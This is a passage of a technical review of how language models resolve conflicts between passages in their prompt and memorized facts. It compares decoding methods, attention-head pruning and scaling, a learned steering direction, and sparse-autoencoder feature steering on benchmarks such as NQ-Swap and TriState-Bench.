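The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs is only 0.06 (treating all other tokens as one), so *AdaCAD* raises the ratios to the power 0.06 instead of 1. The scores become 0.79 for Paris and 0.18 for Lyon, so Paris, the correct answer, still scores highest. The next table adds the Argentina question, whose correct answer is "three", using the probabilities from the earlier example.

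| Rule | τ, capital | Answer | τ, World Cups | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1 | Paris | 1 | two |
| CAD, α = 1 | 2 | Lyon | 2 | three |
| COIECD | 1 | Paris | 2 | three |
| AdaCAD | 1.06 | Paris | 1.10 | two |
| ARR | 0.94 | Paris | 0.90 | two |

AdaCAD keeps "Paris" but fails to correct "two", because the divergence is only 0.10, far below the 0.32 required to produce "three". ARR adjusts in the wrong direction on the second question because the model was more confident in "two" without the document. COIECD gets both questions right because, with the document, "two" and "three" are close enough to trigger the contrast.

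A fixed τ of 1.5 would also get both right, so an adaptive rule has to beat a well-chosen constant as well as the usual one. *AdaCAD* tests this by tuning CAD's α separately for each of five question sets, not including NQ-Swap. With Llama 3 8B, tuned CAD averaged 59.2% and AdaCAD averaged 62.6%. Ordinary decoding averaged 62.9% on the same five sets, so the adaptive rule's overall advantage over ordinary decoding with this model comes entirely from NQ-Swap.

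### Correct and misleading passages

To test both defects, Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench from 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. They first asked each model about every fact in three wordings, without a passage. They counted the model's memory of a fact as right if it answered all three correctly and as wrong if it missed all three. They then supplied either a correct passage or one that substituted a wrong answer. Each of the three conditions in the table contains 400 questions, and the scores are exact-match percentages for Llama 3 8B.

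| Decoding | Correct passage, memory wrong | Misleading passage, memory right | Correct passage, memory right |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 (memory alone) | 2.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 |
| τ = 0.5 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 89.3 |
| τ = 0.75 | 70.5 | 17.8 | 81.8 |
| τ = 1 (ordinary) | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| τ = 2 (CAD) | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| AdaCAD | 51.5 | 3.3 | 48.5 |
| ARR | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |

No constant value of τ does well in both of the first two columns. Moving from memory alone to ordinary decoding lets the model learn from a correct passage but removes nearly all its resistance to a misleading one. Raising τ above 1 made both worse. CAD loses accuracy on correct passages partly because it strengthens Llama 3 8B's tendency to keep writing after the answer.

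ARR did better than any of the constants in the first column and kept a third of the correct memories in the second. On the other three base models, it raised accuracy with misleading passages from 1–5% to 16–23%. Jiang and colleagues say that it did this without reducing correction, but when memory was wrong, those three models' accuracy with correct passages fell by 2 to 4 points. The chat version of Llama 2 13B lost much more, about 18 points, and gained 10.5 points with misleading passages. On the ordinary NQ questions, ARR lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 60.4% to 48.4%.

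The first column also measures something different from NQ-Swap. It contains facts that the model did not know, so memorized answers interfere less with the context, and ordinary decoding already scored 87% to 91% on the three other base models. In NQ-Swap, a false passage contradicts a fact that the model often knows, so a τ above 1 can still switch more answers to match the passage.

### Keeping the answers that the passage supports

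In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) leave τ unchanged and decide after the model has answered. Their procedure, AoR, samples an ordinary answer and checks whether the same words occur in the passage. If they do, it returns the answer unchanged. If not, it generates a replacement with CAD and returns that if it occurs in the passage. Otherwise, it tries Instructive Decoding, which contrasts the normal prompt with one that tells the model to ignore the passage.

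AoR also runs the model on the question without the passage. A "memory veto" rejects any replacement that repeats the resulting answer when the passage favours another one. If neither replacement passes both checks, AoR uses the first one that the veto allows, or the original answer if the veto rejects both.

One test question asks how many games in a row the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team has won. The passage mentions the team's "two longest winning streaks" and gives the longest as 111. Qwen3-8B answered "111", but CAD changed the answer to "two". AoR kept "111" because it appears in the passage. Another passage, altered for NQ-Swap, dates Irish independence to 1971. The model gave the true date, 1922, but AoR replaced it with 1971 because 1922 does not appear in the passage.

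Lee and colleagues tested six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary sampling, AoR raised the average score by 12.5 points on passages altered to support a false answer and by 2.3 points on unaltered passages. Of 24,639 initially correct answers on the unaltered passages, it turned 4 into errors. CAD turned 12.2% of the correct answers into errors, COIECD 11.9% and AdaCAD 3.9%, while drawing a second ordinary sample did so for 2.7%. Tao and Agrawal's no-worse decoding, which applies the contrast only to tokens on which neither run is confident, turned 0.9% into errors but gained only 0.3 points on the altered passages.

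AoR did almost no damage because it cannot change a correct answer that it finds in the passage. The four exceptions were answers that appeared in the passage only inside a longer word, such as "Ghana" in "Ghanaian". The larger gain depends more on the test. On NQ-Swap, AoR scored 65.2, barely ahead of CAD's 64.7 with a prompt telling the model to use only the passage. Most of the 12.5 points came from FaithEval, a multiple-choice test on which AoR raised the score from 63.6% to 80.4%, and the veto alone contributed 6.4 of those points.

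NQ-Swap is also an easy test for a word search. AoR's search caught 99.5% of the answers that the model had repeated from memory, while asking the model to check itself caught only a little over half. Longpre and colleagues had removed the original answer from the whole passage, so the search could hardly fail to flag it. A passage saying that Lyon had replaced Paris as the capital would contain both names, and AoR would accept either.

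The check can also reject a correct inference. After "The capital of France is Lyon", the answer "Rhône" to the river question fails because the word is not in the prompt. AoR would then return the copied word "Lyon" instead, if either repair produced it. On free-form questions, a bare "yes" or "no" passes automatically, so AoR would not change a model's yes-or-no verdict on a syllogism or correct any belief bias in it.

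### A premise to assume or a claim to reject

TriState-Bench and NQ-Swap alter passages in the same way but score the answers differently. When a TriState-Bench passage says that John Adams was the first president of the United States, Jiang and colleagues count "Washington" as the correct answer. The NQ-Swap answer key, which Lee and colleagues use, would require "Adams". When Jiang and colleagues asked for the capital of France with a passage that named Lyon, all four models answered "Lyon" under ordinary decoding. That answer is wrong if the model is supposed to check the passage, but right if the user wants the model to take it as a premise.

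A rule that computes τ from the two distributions alone gives the same answer in both cases if their probabilities match, so it must be wrong in one of them. Suppose the earlier passage had stated that Lyon was the capital, and the model had still given Paris 0.80 and Lyon 0.15. CAD's "Lyon" would then follow the premise, and the "Paris" that all the other rules produced would be wrong.

A model's confidence in its memory is not enough to decide when the context should win. Confidence was a fair guide to which source was right in TriState-Bench, because the misleading passages contradicted facts that the model recalled reliably and the correct ones supplied facts that it reliably missed. But a logic exercise may start from a premise that contradicts a very well-known fact, and the model's high confidence in that fact would make ARR steer away from the premise.

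A model may assign different probabilities after "Suppose that the capital of France is Lyon" than after "A website claims that the capital of France is Lyon." A decoding rule could amplify this difference, but only if the model already distinguished the two prompts. None of these studies varied the wording in this way.

When Lee and colleagues told the models to use only the passage, even if it contradicted what they knew, scores rose 2.2 points on altered passages and barely fell on unaltered ones. Instructive Decoding, in which both runs see the passage and only the instruction differs, added 5.8 points on altered passages without lowering the average on unaltered ones. CAD added 7.8 points but lost 2.1 on unaltered passages. Contrasting two instructions therefore did less harm on unaltered passages than removing the passage from one run, as CAD does, but the researchers had still decided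 in advance that the passage should win.

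## Scaling and removing attention heads

Decoding methods act after the network has produced its logits. Editing attention heads acts earlier, while information about both answers is still moving to the last position. If some heads bring in the stated answer and others the memorized one, an engineer could control which answer the model gives by scaling the right heads up or down. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 seemed to find such heads, and editing them had large effects on the answers. Later work found that the same head can promote either answer, depending on the prompt.

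### One head in Pythia

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question "What is the capital of Poland?" They paired every country with every other country's capital, for a total of 62,992 prompts, and checked whether each reply contained the stated capital (here London) or the memorized one (Warsaw). Their main model, the small research model Pythia-1.4b, named the stated capital on 26% of the prompts, the memorized one on 43%, and neither on 31%. Pythia's training data are public, so they could also count how often each name occurs there. The model was more likely to answer from memory when the country's name was common in the data, and more likely to give the stated city when that city's name was rare.

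Yu and colleagues used head attribution to find the heads responsible. The output of an attention block is the sum of its heads' outputs, so multiplying one head's output at the last position by the unembedding matrix gives the amount that head adds directly to the logits of Warsaw and London. The difference between the two amounts shows which answer the head favours. They calculated this difference for all 384 heads on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory. Head 7 in layer 15 (15.7) was one of several that consistently favoured the memorized answer.

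They then multiplied the head's output by a steering strength α. Setting α = 1 leaves the model unchanged, α = 0 removes the head, and a negative α reverses its effect. Suppose the head normally adds 2 more to Warsaw's logit than to London's. At α = −0.7, it adds 1.4 more to London's. This change of 3.4 in the logit difference multiplies the odds of London over Warsaw by about 30, not counting any effects through later layers.

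A scaling factor of −0.7 worked best. It changed the model's answer to the stated capital on 86% of the 100 tuning prompts that the model had answered from memory. On the full set, stated answers rose from 26% to 86% and memorized ones fell from 43% to 4%. Steering the model toward memorized answers was much harder, as turning the same head up raised them only to 50%.

After the edit, the model mostly copied the first sentence of its prompt. The number of replies that began as the prompt does, with "The capital of", the country's name and "is", rose from 7,961 to 57,440, or 91% of replies. Of these 57,440, 92% named the stated capital, and they account for nearly all the stated answers. The copying also explains why stated answers rose by 60 points while memorized ones fell by only 39. Many of the replies that had named neither city were failures like "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of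 Antigua and Barbuda", and copying the prompt's sentence fixed a lot of them too.

The edit did not work beyond capitals. When Yu and colleagues scaled head 15.7 by the same α on CounterFact, whose facts cover many subjects, both stated and memorized answers became less common and invalid ones increased. They suggest that the head handles geography in particular. When they broke its weights down into the main directions in which it can write to the residual stream, many corresponded to words such as "Italian", "Athens" and "Brazil". But another head, 11.11, had a similar effect on the capital prompts even though its weights showed no clear theme.

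### Heads that suppress copying

A year later, Ortu and colleagues examined GPT-2 small's attention heads on their redefinition prompts, such as the one stating that Google developed the iPhone. Several heads strongly favoured the false word, "Google". Two heads, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 (layer 11, head 10), favoured "Apple" and together supplied 70% of all the heads' contributions in that direction. Both attend mainly to "Google" and lower its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head in the network. They seem to suppress copying, since they do not raise "Apple" to match and the logit they give it is below the average for their layers.

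Removing both heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, a drop of about 350 answers across 10,000 prompts. Strengthening the heads had a larger effect. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied each head's attention to the false word by 5, factual answers rose from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised them from 30% to 50%. Like Meng and colleagues' tests, these compare only the true and false words, so lowering the score of "Google" far enough counts as a success.

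This result changes what "memory head" can mean. Head attribution uses the difference between two logits, and two different heads can produce the same difference. The numbers below are invented.

| Head | Adds to "Apple" | Adds to "Google" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the fact | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suppresses copying | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A head that recalls who developed the iPhone and a head that suppresses copying from the context would both count as memory heads. But the suppressor doesn't depend on stored information about the iPhone's developer, and it could work the same way for a product that doesn't exist. Removing the recall head weakens the memory itself, while removing the suppressor leaves the memory intact and makes copying easier, so the model can follow the context without believing the fact any less.

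It is unclear which kind head 15.7 is. Yu and colleagues reported only the difference between the logits. The geographical words show what the head affects but not whether it raises or lowers their logits, because the sign of each direction in that analysis is arbitrary. If the head suppresses copying, multiplying it by −0.7 would make it promote copying, which would fit the tens of thousands of repeated sentences, but neither paper tested this.

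### Path patching and PH3

Removing a head also changes what later heads receive, which makes it hard to tell what the head itself contributed. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with PH3, a method that uses path patching to score every head and then switches off those that work against the desired answer.

To score heads for the stated answer, they run the model on "The capital of France is Rome" and a question about the capital, and record every head's output. They do the same with a placeholder for an unknown word instead of "Rome". Finally they rerun the original prompt with all heads frozen at their original outputs except the one they are testing, which gets its output from the placeholder run. The score compares the first and last of these runs:

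score = [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in the original run − [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in the patched run

A positive score means that the head's response to the word "Rome" favours the answer "Rome", and a negative score means that it works against that answer. Jin and colleagues average the scores over many prompts, rank all heads, and set the outputs of the lowest-scoring k% to zero. They choose k from six values between 1 and 15 using 200 development examples. Pruning 5% of heads, or 60 of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL, usually works well for capitals. To favour memory instead, they swap the two answers in the formula and replace the country's name with the placeholder.

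A head that simply reads "France" and adds "Paris" should produce much the same output whether or not the prompt mentions Rome. Its score under the formula would be close to zero, so PH3 would tend not to remove it. The lowest scores go to heads that respond to "Rome" by making it less likely relative to "Paris", as Ortu and colleagues' suppressors would. PH3 may therefore favour the context largely by removing suppression. There is also some evidence for heads that recall the memorized fact. Jin and colleagues identified memory heads with another method, based on gradients, and converted each head's output into logits. The memorized capital ranked first much more often for these heads than for context heads.

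The next table averages their results on capitals over eight models, from GPT-2 XL to LLaMA 2 13B. They kept only questions that the model could answer from memory. The instruction told the model to use one source and ignore the other.

| Method | Memorized answers when favouring memory (%) | Stated answers when favouring context (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Instruction | 20.8 | 85.3 |
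| Context-aware decoding | not applicable | 77.7 |
| PH3 | 93.7 | 88.8 |
| PH3 and instruction | not tested | 98.4 |

PH3 steers models toward the context and toward memorized facts about equally well, which no other method in the table does. However, a plain instruction to favour the context comes within 4 points of PH3. Models told to ignore the context followed it more often than they did without that instruction.

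The heads that Jin and colleagues identified using questions about capitals also shifted answers about official languages, countries and continents, though these are all still geography. On questions about continents, pruning heads to favour the context reduced OPT-1.3B's memorized answers from 19% to 2%, but it also reduced answers that matched the context from 81% to 44%, so more than half of the model's replies gave neither answer.

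On ordinary NQ questions with retrieved passages, pruning 3% of the heads raised GPT-2 XL's recall from 45.6% to 52.2%, but pruning 5% raised it only to 49.4%. Across the three models tested, pruning 3% produced an average gain of 4.8 points. The paper gives this average as 6.2 points, but that figure matches the results for pruning combined with an instruction. Jin and colleagues say that the effect on the models' other abilities remains unexplored.

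These results, like those from 2023, are now dated. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and most of the others were older and weaker.

### Heads whose effect reverses

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested how pruning attention heads with PH3 to favour memory affects answers to simple factual prompts that contain no false statement. Llama 2 7B lost 2 points of accuracy and Llama 3 8B gained 2, but Gemma 2B fell from 78.1% to 61.2%, and from 73.0% to 33.3% on questions about who wrote a book. The pruning was meant to strengthen Gemma's use of memory, but some of the heads it removed must have been helping with recall.

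Li, Chen and Tong also compared two kinds of conflict. In one, the prompt gives a single false sentence naming Beijing as the capital of France, then repeats it without its last word for the model to complete. In the other, a paragraph supports the false claim by describing Beijing as the heart of France, and a question follows. They removed Gemma's heads one at a time and picked the four whose removal most increased the probability of the stated answer after a false sentence. They then removed the same four heads when the prompt contained the paragraph.

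| Head removed | Change in P(stated answer), false sentence | Change in P(stated answer), false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

All four heads suppress the stated answer in the first column, but two of them, 9.3 and 13.5, support it in the second. Removing those two to make the model follow its context would instead make the memorized answer more likely on prompts of the second kind.

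Li, Chen and Tong conclude that one head can contribute to both context and memory, which they call superposition. The table doesn't quite prove this, because the measured effect of removing a head includes the responses of later layers. Head 9.3 may do the same thing on both prompts while later heads use its output differently. The prompts also differ in more than the strength of the conflict, since the paragraph repeats "Beijing" three times and ends with a question and the start of an answer. Either way, the label "memory head" isn't enough to predict what removing the head will do on a new kind of prompt.

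To show how one head could carry both, they constructed a toy model with two layers and one head in each. The first head passes along information about the preceding token. The second uses this to find what came after an earlier occurrence of the current word, and copies it. The same second head also looks up a memorized fact about the subject. Li, Chen and Tong prove that such a model can do both tasks perfectly, and that ordinary training can produce the dual-purpose head in a simplified setting. When the tasks conflict, the model gives the memorized answer if

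e^C₁ × C₃ < e^C₂ × C₄

and the copied one otherwise. C₁ and C₂ measure how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy and to the subject, while C₃ and C₄ measure how strongly it then writes each answer. Both answers pass through one head, and the balance depends on what that head attends to.

Heads can also counteract one another. Li, Chen and Tong looked for heads whose removal made Gemma more likely to give the memorized answer after a false paragraph. Removing the best one raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing the best ten, each of which had helped on its own, raised it to only 0.14. Removing some heads changes the inputs to later ones, which then no longer behave as they did when tested singly. They relate this to the "Hydra effect", in which other layers compensate for a removed layer.

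### Running the model twice

The toy model illustrates a possible way around this problem. Suppose its second head mostly copies "Lyon" but recalls "Paris" once the first head is removed. The table gives invented contributions to the "Lyon" and "Paris" logits.

| Second head's contribution | "Lyon" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | +3 | +0.5 |
| After removing the first head | 0 | +2 |
| After removing both heads | 0 | 0 |
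| After removing the first head and subtracting the second head's original output | −3 | +1.5 |

Removing both heads eliminates the recalled fact as well as the copying. Subtracting the second head's original output mostly removes copying, because that head mostly copied in the original run.

This is the idea behind JuICE, short for Just Run Twice. In the first run, JuICE saves the outputs of selected heads. In the second, it adds α times each saved output to that head's new output, so α = 0 leaves the head unchanged and α = −1 subtracts the saved output once. Some heads get a positive α, up to 5, and others get a negative α, down to −3. Like context-aware decoding, JuICE needs a second run of the model. It also needs memory for the saved outputs.

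Li, Chen and Tong choose the heads using very few examples. To favour memory, they test four facts about capitals in three conditions: with no false statement, with a false sentence and with a false paragraph. They scale one head at a time and discard any head whose scaling lowers the probability of the desired answer in any condition. Depending on the model's size, they keep the 5 or 10 best remaining heads to strengthen and as many to weaken. They set α on separate validation data.

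The next table gives Gemma 2B's accuracy in favouring memory, averaged over six sets of facts on subjects such as athletes, authors and companies.

| Method | No false statement | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| JuICE's heads, scaled in one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

JuICE almost restored the accuracy that Gemma had without any false statement, and the second run contributed 16 to 21 points in the two kinds of conflict. On Llama 3 8B, PH3 scored 78.1% after a false sentence, fairly close to JuICE's 84.2%, but only 39.2% after a false paragraph, where JuICE scored 84.7%. JuICE's heads were selected using capitals alone but also worked for sports and company founders, a much broader transfer than Yu and colleagues had found. Rewording the prompts reduced Llama 3's score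 after a false sentence to 70.8%.

The results for favouring the context are more mixed. These are the accuracies on NQ-Swap.

| Model | No intervention | Context-aware decoding | PH3 | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 38.7 | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.5 | 29.8 | 48.2 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.5 | 34.7 | 25.3 | 35.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 17.1 | 41.0 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| Phi-2 | 24.8 | 41.1 | 24.6 | 30.1 |
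| StableLM 2 1.6B | 10.4 | 37.0 | 11.5 | 13.0 |

Context-aware decoding did best on three of the six models, and its average is higher than JuICE's, 40.1% against 35.6%. Only on Llama 2 did JuICE beat it clearly. (Other studies put Llama 3 8B near 47% on NQ-Swap without any intervention, so the prompt or the scoring here must have been less forgiving.)

JuICE still has the best overall average for every model in Li, Chen and Tong's results, because four of their five tests come from MemoTrap. On proverbs with an unexpected last word, JuICE raised Gemma's accuracy from 26.5% to 74.6%, while context-aware decoding reached 37.1%. But they had selected JuICE's heads on proverbs of this kind and tuned its α, whereas they ran context-aware decoding at a fixed α of 1. The overall comparison for OLMo is also doubtful, because context-aware decoding and a plain instruction have identical scores on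 all four MemoTrap tests.

### Separate sources, shared heads

The two answers start out at different positions in the prompt. Ortu and colleagues found that in GPT-2's early layers, the true word is most visible at the position of the subject, "iPhone", and the false word at its own position. Jin and colleagues took cases where GPT-2 XL had answered from memory and blocked the last token's attention to parts of the prompt. The memorized answer became more likely when they blocked the stated capital and less likely when they blocked the country's name in the false statement. An engineer can therefore disrupt one source without disrupting the other, at least by controlling which positions the heads read.

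The prompt and the model's memory may not each have their own set of heads. Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one naming a country's true capital and the other a false one. The model gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, but the blocking experiments indicated that it now copied the answer from the prompt instead of recalling it from the country's name. Memory had apparently helped decide which word to copy. A model may therefore be copying from the prompt even when its answer agrees with memory.

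*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studied models that answer questions about images, including LLaVA-NeXT, using pictures that contradict common knowledge. It identified 20 heads that on average favour the memorized fact and 20 that favour the picture, mostly in the final layers. But Li, Chen and Tong found that averages over one kind of prompt are unreliable. Citing the reversals they reported, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes that Yu and colleagues' observation does not generalize well and that editing a single head may not steer models reliably.

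Even a very large effect from one edit is weak evidence of a dedicated pathway. Multiplying a head's output by −0.7 roughly reverses it, which can override the rest of the network whether or not the head normally determines the answer. A small effect is just as ambiguous, because other heads may have compensated. The evidence is better for heads that perform a recognizable operation, such as copying a word or suppressing the copy. Either operation can make the true answer more or less likely, depending on which word the prompt contains.

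For belief bias, head edits are in much the same position as the decoding methods. In the tests that favoured the context, the prompt contained the desired answer. Only Pythia's replies have been analysed in detail, and there the edit worked by making the model repeat a sentence. After "The capital of France is Lyon", such an edit might well make a model answer "Lyon" when asked which river runs through the French capital. Jin and colleagues left questions that require reasoning with both the context and memory to future work.

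## A one-dimensional control and sparse features for choosing context or memory

Editing attention heads changes the routes by which each answer reaches the end of the prompt. If a model also represents the choice between context and memory separately from the two answers, an engineer could change that choice directly. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found that a single number controls most of this choice in three model families. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) controlled it by editing dozens of features in each of several layers.

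### An instruction to follow or ignore the context

NQ-Swap prompts don't specify whether the model should answer from the context or from memory. Minder and colleagues add an instruction that does. Each item has two versions with the same passage and question, one with an instruction to consider only the context and the other with an instruction to ignore it. If the passage gives London as the capital of France, the correct answer is London under the first instruction and Paris under the second.

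The metric is pair accuracy, the share of items for which the model answers both versions correctly. A model that always copies from the passage scores zero, and so does one that always answers from memory. A model that was right 90% of the time on each version, with independent errors, would score 81%.

Most of the passages come from a set of false encyclopedia-style paragraphs that a language model wrote. One describes a Finnish-born artist, Pasi Rautiainen, who moves to Tunisia and receives honorary citizenship, and the model has to say where he is a citizen. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples, and it reached a pair accuracy of about 90%. With ten worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, it reached about 88%.

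### The layers that set the choice

They used activation patching to find where the instruction takes effect. They ran the model on both versions of an item, then copied the outputs of some attention blocks at the last token from one run into the other. If the answer flips, those blocks carry information that depends on the instruction.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, which gives more than four billion possible sets of layers to patch, so Minder and colleagues narrowed the search. They patched a growing range of layers until the other answer became likely at some point in the network, trimmed the range from the front, and then added any later layers that suppressed the answer again. In both directions, patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the answer.

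These layers might carry the answer or only the choice of source. Minder and colleagues decoded the residual stream after each layer and found that the context answer stayed unlikely until after layer 24, long after the patched layers. This suggests that the model selects a source before it retrieves the answer. They also kept the instruction fixed and swapped the answers, for example by patching from a question about France into one about Italy. Both the context answer and the memorized one depended on layer 24, which may use the choice of source to retrieve the matching answer.

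The sequence is less clear for memorized answers. According to the paper's appendix, attention in layers 13 to 18 plays a large part in retrieving them, and these layers overlap with the ones that set the choice between context and memory.

### Learning and setting one number

At layer 16, the residual stream at the last token is a vector h of 4,096 numbers. Minder and colleagues looked for a direction in this space, given by a unit vector u, that captures whether the model answers from the context or from memory. The dot product u·h gives the position of h along that direction as a single number.

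They did not compute u by subtracting averages, as researchers usually do for a steering vector. They took the two versions of an item, moved only the value of u·h from one run to the other, and trained u to make the model give the other version's answer. The model's weights stayed fixed during this training. They then deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value by hand:

new h = h + (c − u·h) × u

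This replaces the old value along u with c and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. For Llama, c = 6 selects the context and c = −6 selects memory. c is a target value, whereas the steering strength α in most other methods is a multiplier. Setting c to 6 therefore adds 4 units of u for a prompt that starts at 2, and 11 units for one that starts at −5. The signs and sizes of c can't be compared across models. For Mistral 7B, −5 selects the context and 5 selects memory, while for Gemma 2 9B the values are 150 and −100.

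In this experiment, the fine-tuned Llama had a pair accuracy of 95% with written instructions, and 83% with the instructions removed and the value, a single number in one layer, set by hand. Without an instruction, the two versions of an item are identical, so an unsteered model would give both the same answer and score zero, and the entire 83% is due to setting that number.

The same u also worked in models that had never been fine-tuned on the task. The ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B reached 73%, well above its score with written instructions. The base model, which has no training in following instructions, scored 0% without examples in the prompt. With ten examples, it scored higher than both its result with written instructions and the steered fine-tuned model. Steering was relatively ineffective on a fine-tuned version of the base model. Still, fine-tuning cannot have created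 the direction if models without that fine-tuning respond so strongly to it.

Minder and colleagues also measured u·h with the instructions back in the prompt. The two instructions produced distinct values in models that did well on the task and similar values in models that did poorly. Across versions of Llama, the distance between the two average values had a correlation of 0.908 with pair accuracy, and the correlation was above 0.87 for Mistral and Gemma. A model can evidently fail to turn an instruction into the right value but still respond correctly when someone sets that value directly. However, the correlation may partly reflect how they found u. They learned it from a fine-tuned model that was good at the task, so it may fit less similar models less well.

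They also tried the control on questions that need an extra step. In some, the passage states that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, and the model has to name the country Tunis is in. In others, the passage redefines part of a calculation. Steering did about as well as written instructions or better, but it generally worked better when the model could copy the answer. For example, after "(5+1)/2 = 7" the model only has to repeat 7, while after "5+1 = 8" it has to halve 8 to get 4.

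### Sparse autoencoders

Zhao and colleagues started from a different idea, that a direction in the residual stream usually mixes several meanings, so adding a vector changes more than intended. Their method, SpARE, therefore works through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a residual vector as a sum of features:

h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ

Each feature f is a fixed vector that the autoencoder has learned, its activation z is the amount of that feature in h, and b is a constant vector. The activations are never negative, and nearly all are zero for any given input. For Llama 3 8B, n is 131,072, or 32 times the length of h. The autoencoder learns to reproduce h accurately with a few active features, which researchers hope will give each feature a single meaning.

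To find the relevant features, Zhao and colleagues ran a model on prompts with a knowledge conflict, without steering it, and sorted the prompts by whether the model answered from the context or from memory. They recorded every feature's activation at the last token and calculated its mutual information with the source:

I = Σ P(z, y) × log[P(z, y) / (P(z) × P(y))]

Here y is the source the model used, and the sum runs over all combinations of z and y. Suppose the model gives 100 answers, 50 from each source. A feature active for 40 of the context answers and 10 of the memorized ones has a mutual information of 0.28 bits, while one active for 25 of each has none. Perfect prediction would give 1 bit. SpARE keeps the features with the highest scores and assigns each to the source for which its average activation is higher. In Gemma 2 9B, this selected 238 context features and 163 memory features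 from almost 800,000 in six layers.

To steer toward the context, SpARE removes memory features and adds context features:

amount removed = min(z, average z for memorized answers)

amount added = max(average z for context answers − z, 0)

If a memory feature averages 3 on memorized answers and has an activation of 2, SpARE removes 2. If a context feature averages 5 on context answers and has an activation of 1, SpARE adds 4. It multiplies each amount by the feature's vector, adds up the results, multiplies the total by α and adds it to h. Zhao and colleagues used α = 2 for Llama 3 and α = 3 for steering Gemma toward the context, so their edits went well past the averages. They applied the edits only at the last token of the prompt.

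The original h stays in place because the autoencoder reconstructs it imperfectly. Editing the activations and replacing h with the reconstruction reduced accuracy almost to zero.

### SpARE's results

The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the one in the passage. MacNoise is another set of questions with passages that support a false answer. ActAdd adds the average residual vector for context answers and subtracts the average for memorized ones. Each example in the fourth row shows a conflict between context and memory where the answer comes from the context.

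| Method | NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B | NQ-Swap, Gemma 2 9B | MacNoise, Llama 3 8B | MacNoise, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42.7 | 46.0 | 69.4 | 59.3 |
| ActAdd | 51.9 | 46.9 | 73.0 | 59.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 65.7 | 63.1 | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| Examples in the prompt | 73.4 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 47.2 |
| SpARE | 77.7 | 73.8 | 92.2 | 88.0 |

SpARE beat context-aware decoding by an average of 15 points with Llama 2 7B included. This comparison is fairer than some earlier ones because Zhao and colleagues tuned the strength of context-aware decoding for each model. A cruder method came close to SpARE on MacNoise by replacing the whole residual vector at one layer with an average vector from context answers. It scored 88.5% on Llama 3 and 86.9% on Llama 2, where SpARE scored 87.3%, but it did not help on NQ-Swap.

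Steering toward memory was harder. SpARE raised Llama 3's memorized answers on NQ-Swap from 26.6% to 47.5%, while context-aware decoding with a negative α reached 33.7%. On average, SpARE led context-aware decoding by about 6 points when steering toward memory. According to the paper, SpARE's advantage over contrastive decoding is especially clear for memory, but its lead over context-aware decoding is larger for context.

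Part of SpARE's gain comes from replies that originally matched neither the context answer nor the memorized one, perhaps because they had the wrong wording or length. On NQ-Swap, SpARE increased Llama 3's context answers by 35 points, but only 26.6% of its original answers had come from memory, so at least 8 points must have come from these other replies. Across all three models and both tests, this minimum ranges from 1.5 to 12 points.

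Zhao and colleagues also tried parts of the edit alone. When they removed features without adding any, the model gave neither the context answer nor the memorized one, so the memory features do not merely block a context answer the model would otherwise give. Only adding features did worse than no steering. A third variant, which ignored the current activations and made the same edit on every prompt, had almost no effect.

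### One direction or many features

Although SpARE uses 401 features, it adds a single vector to h in each layer it edits, as Minder and colleagues do, because features are vectors and adding up any number of them in one layer gives one vector. The direction of SpARE's vector varies from prompt to prompt, while Minder and colleagues keep the direction fixed and vary only a single number, the amount they add.

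If the later layers mainly respond to the value along u, SpARE would work to the extent that its combined edit points along u. For example, an edit of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees to u would change that value by 5 and move the residual stream 8.7 units perpendicular to u. The change along u would affect whether the model uses context or memory, while the perpendicular change would do nothing useful or cause side effects.

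Later work on the features supports this view. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B with one feature at a time. In two layers, some single features changed more answers than SpARE's whole set. Their method, KPI, steers each feature separately, records which other features become more active, and keeps the features that many others activate. It needed only eight features for Gemma.

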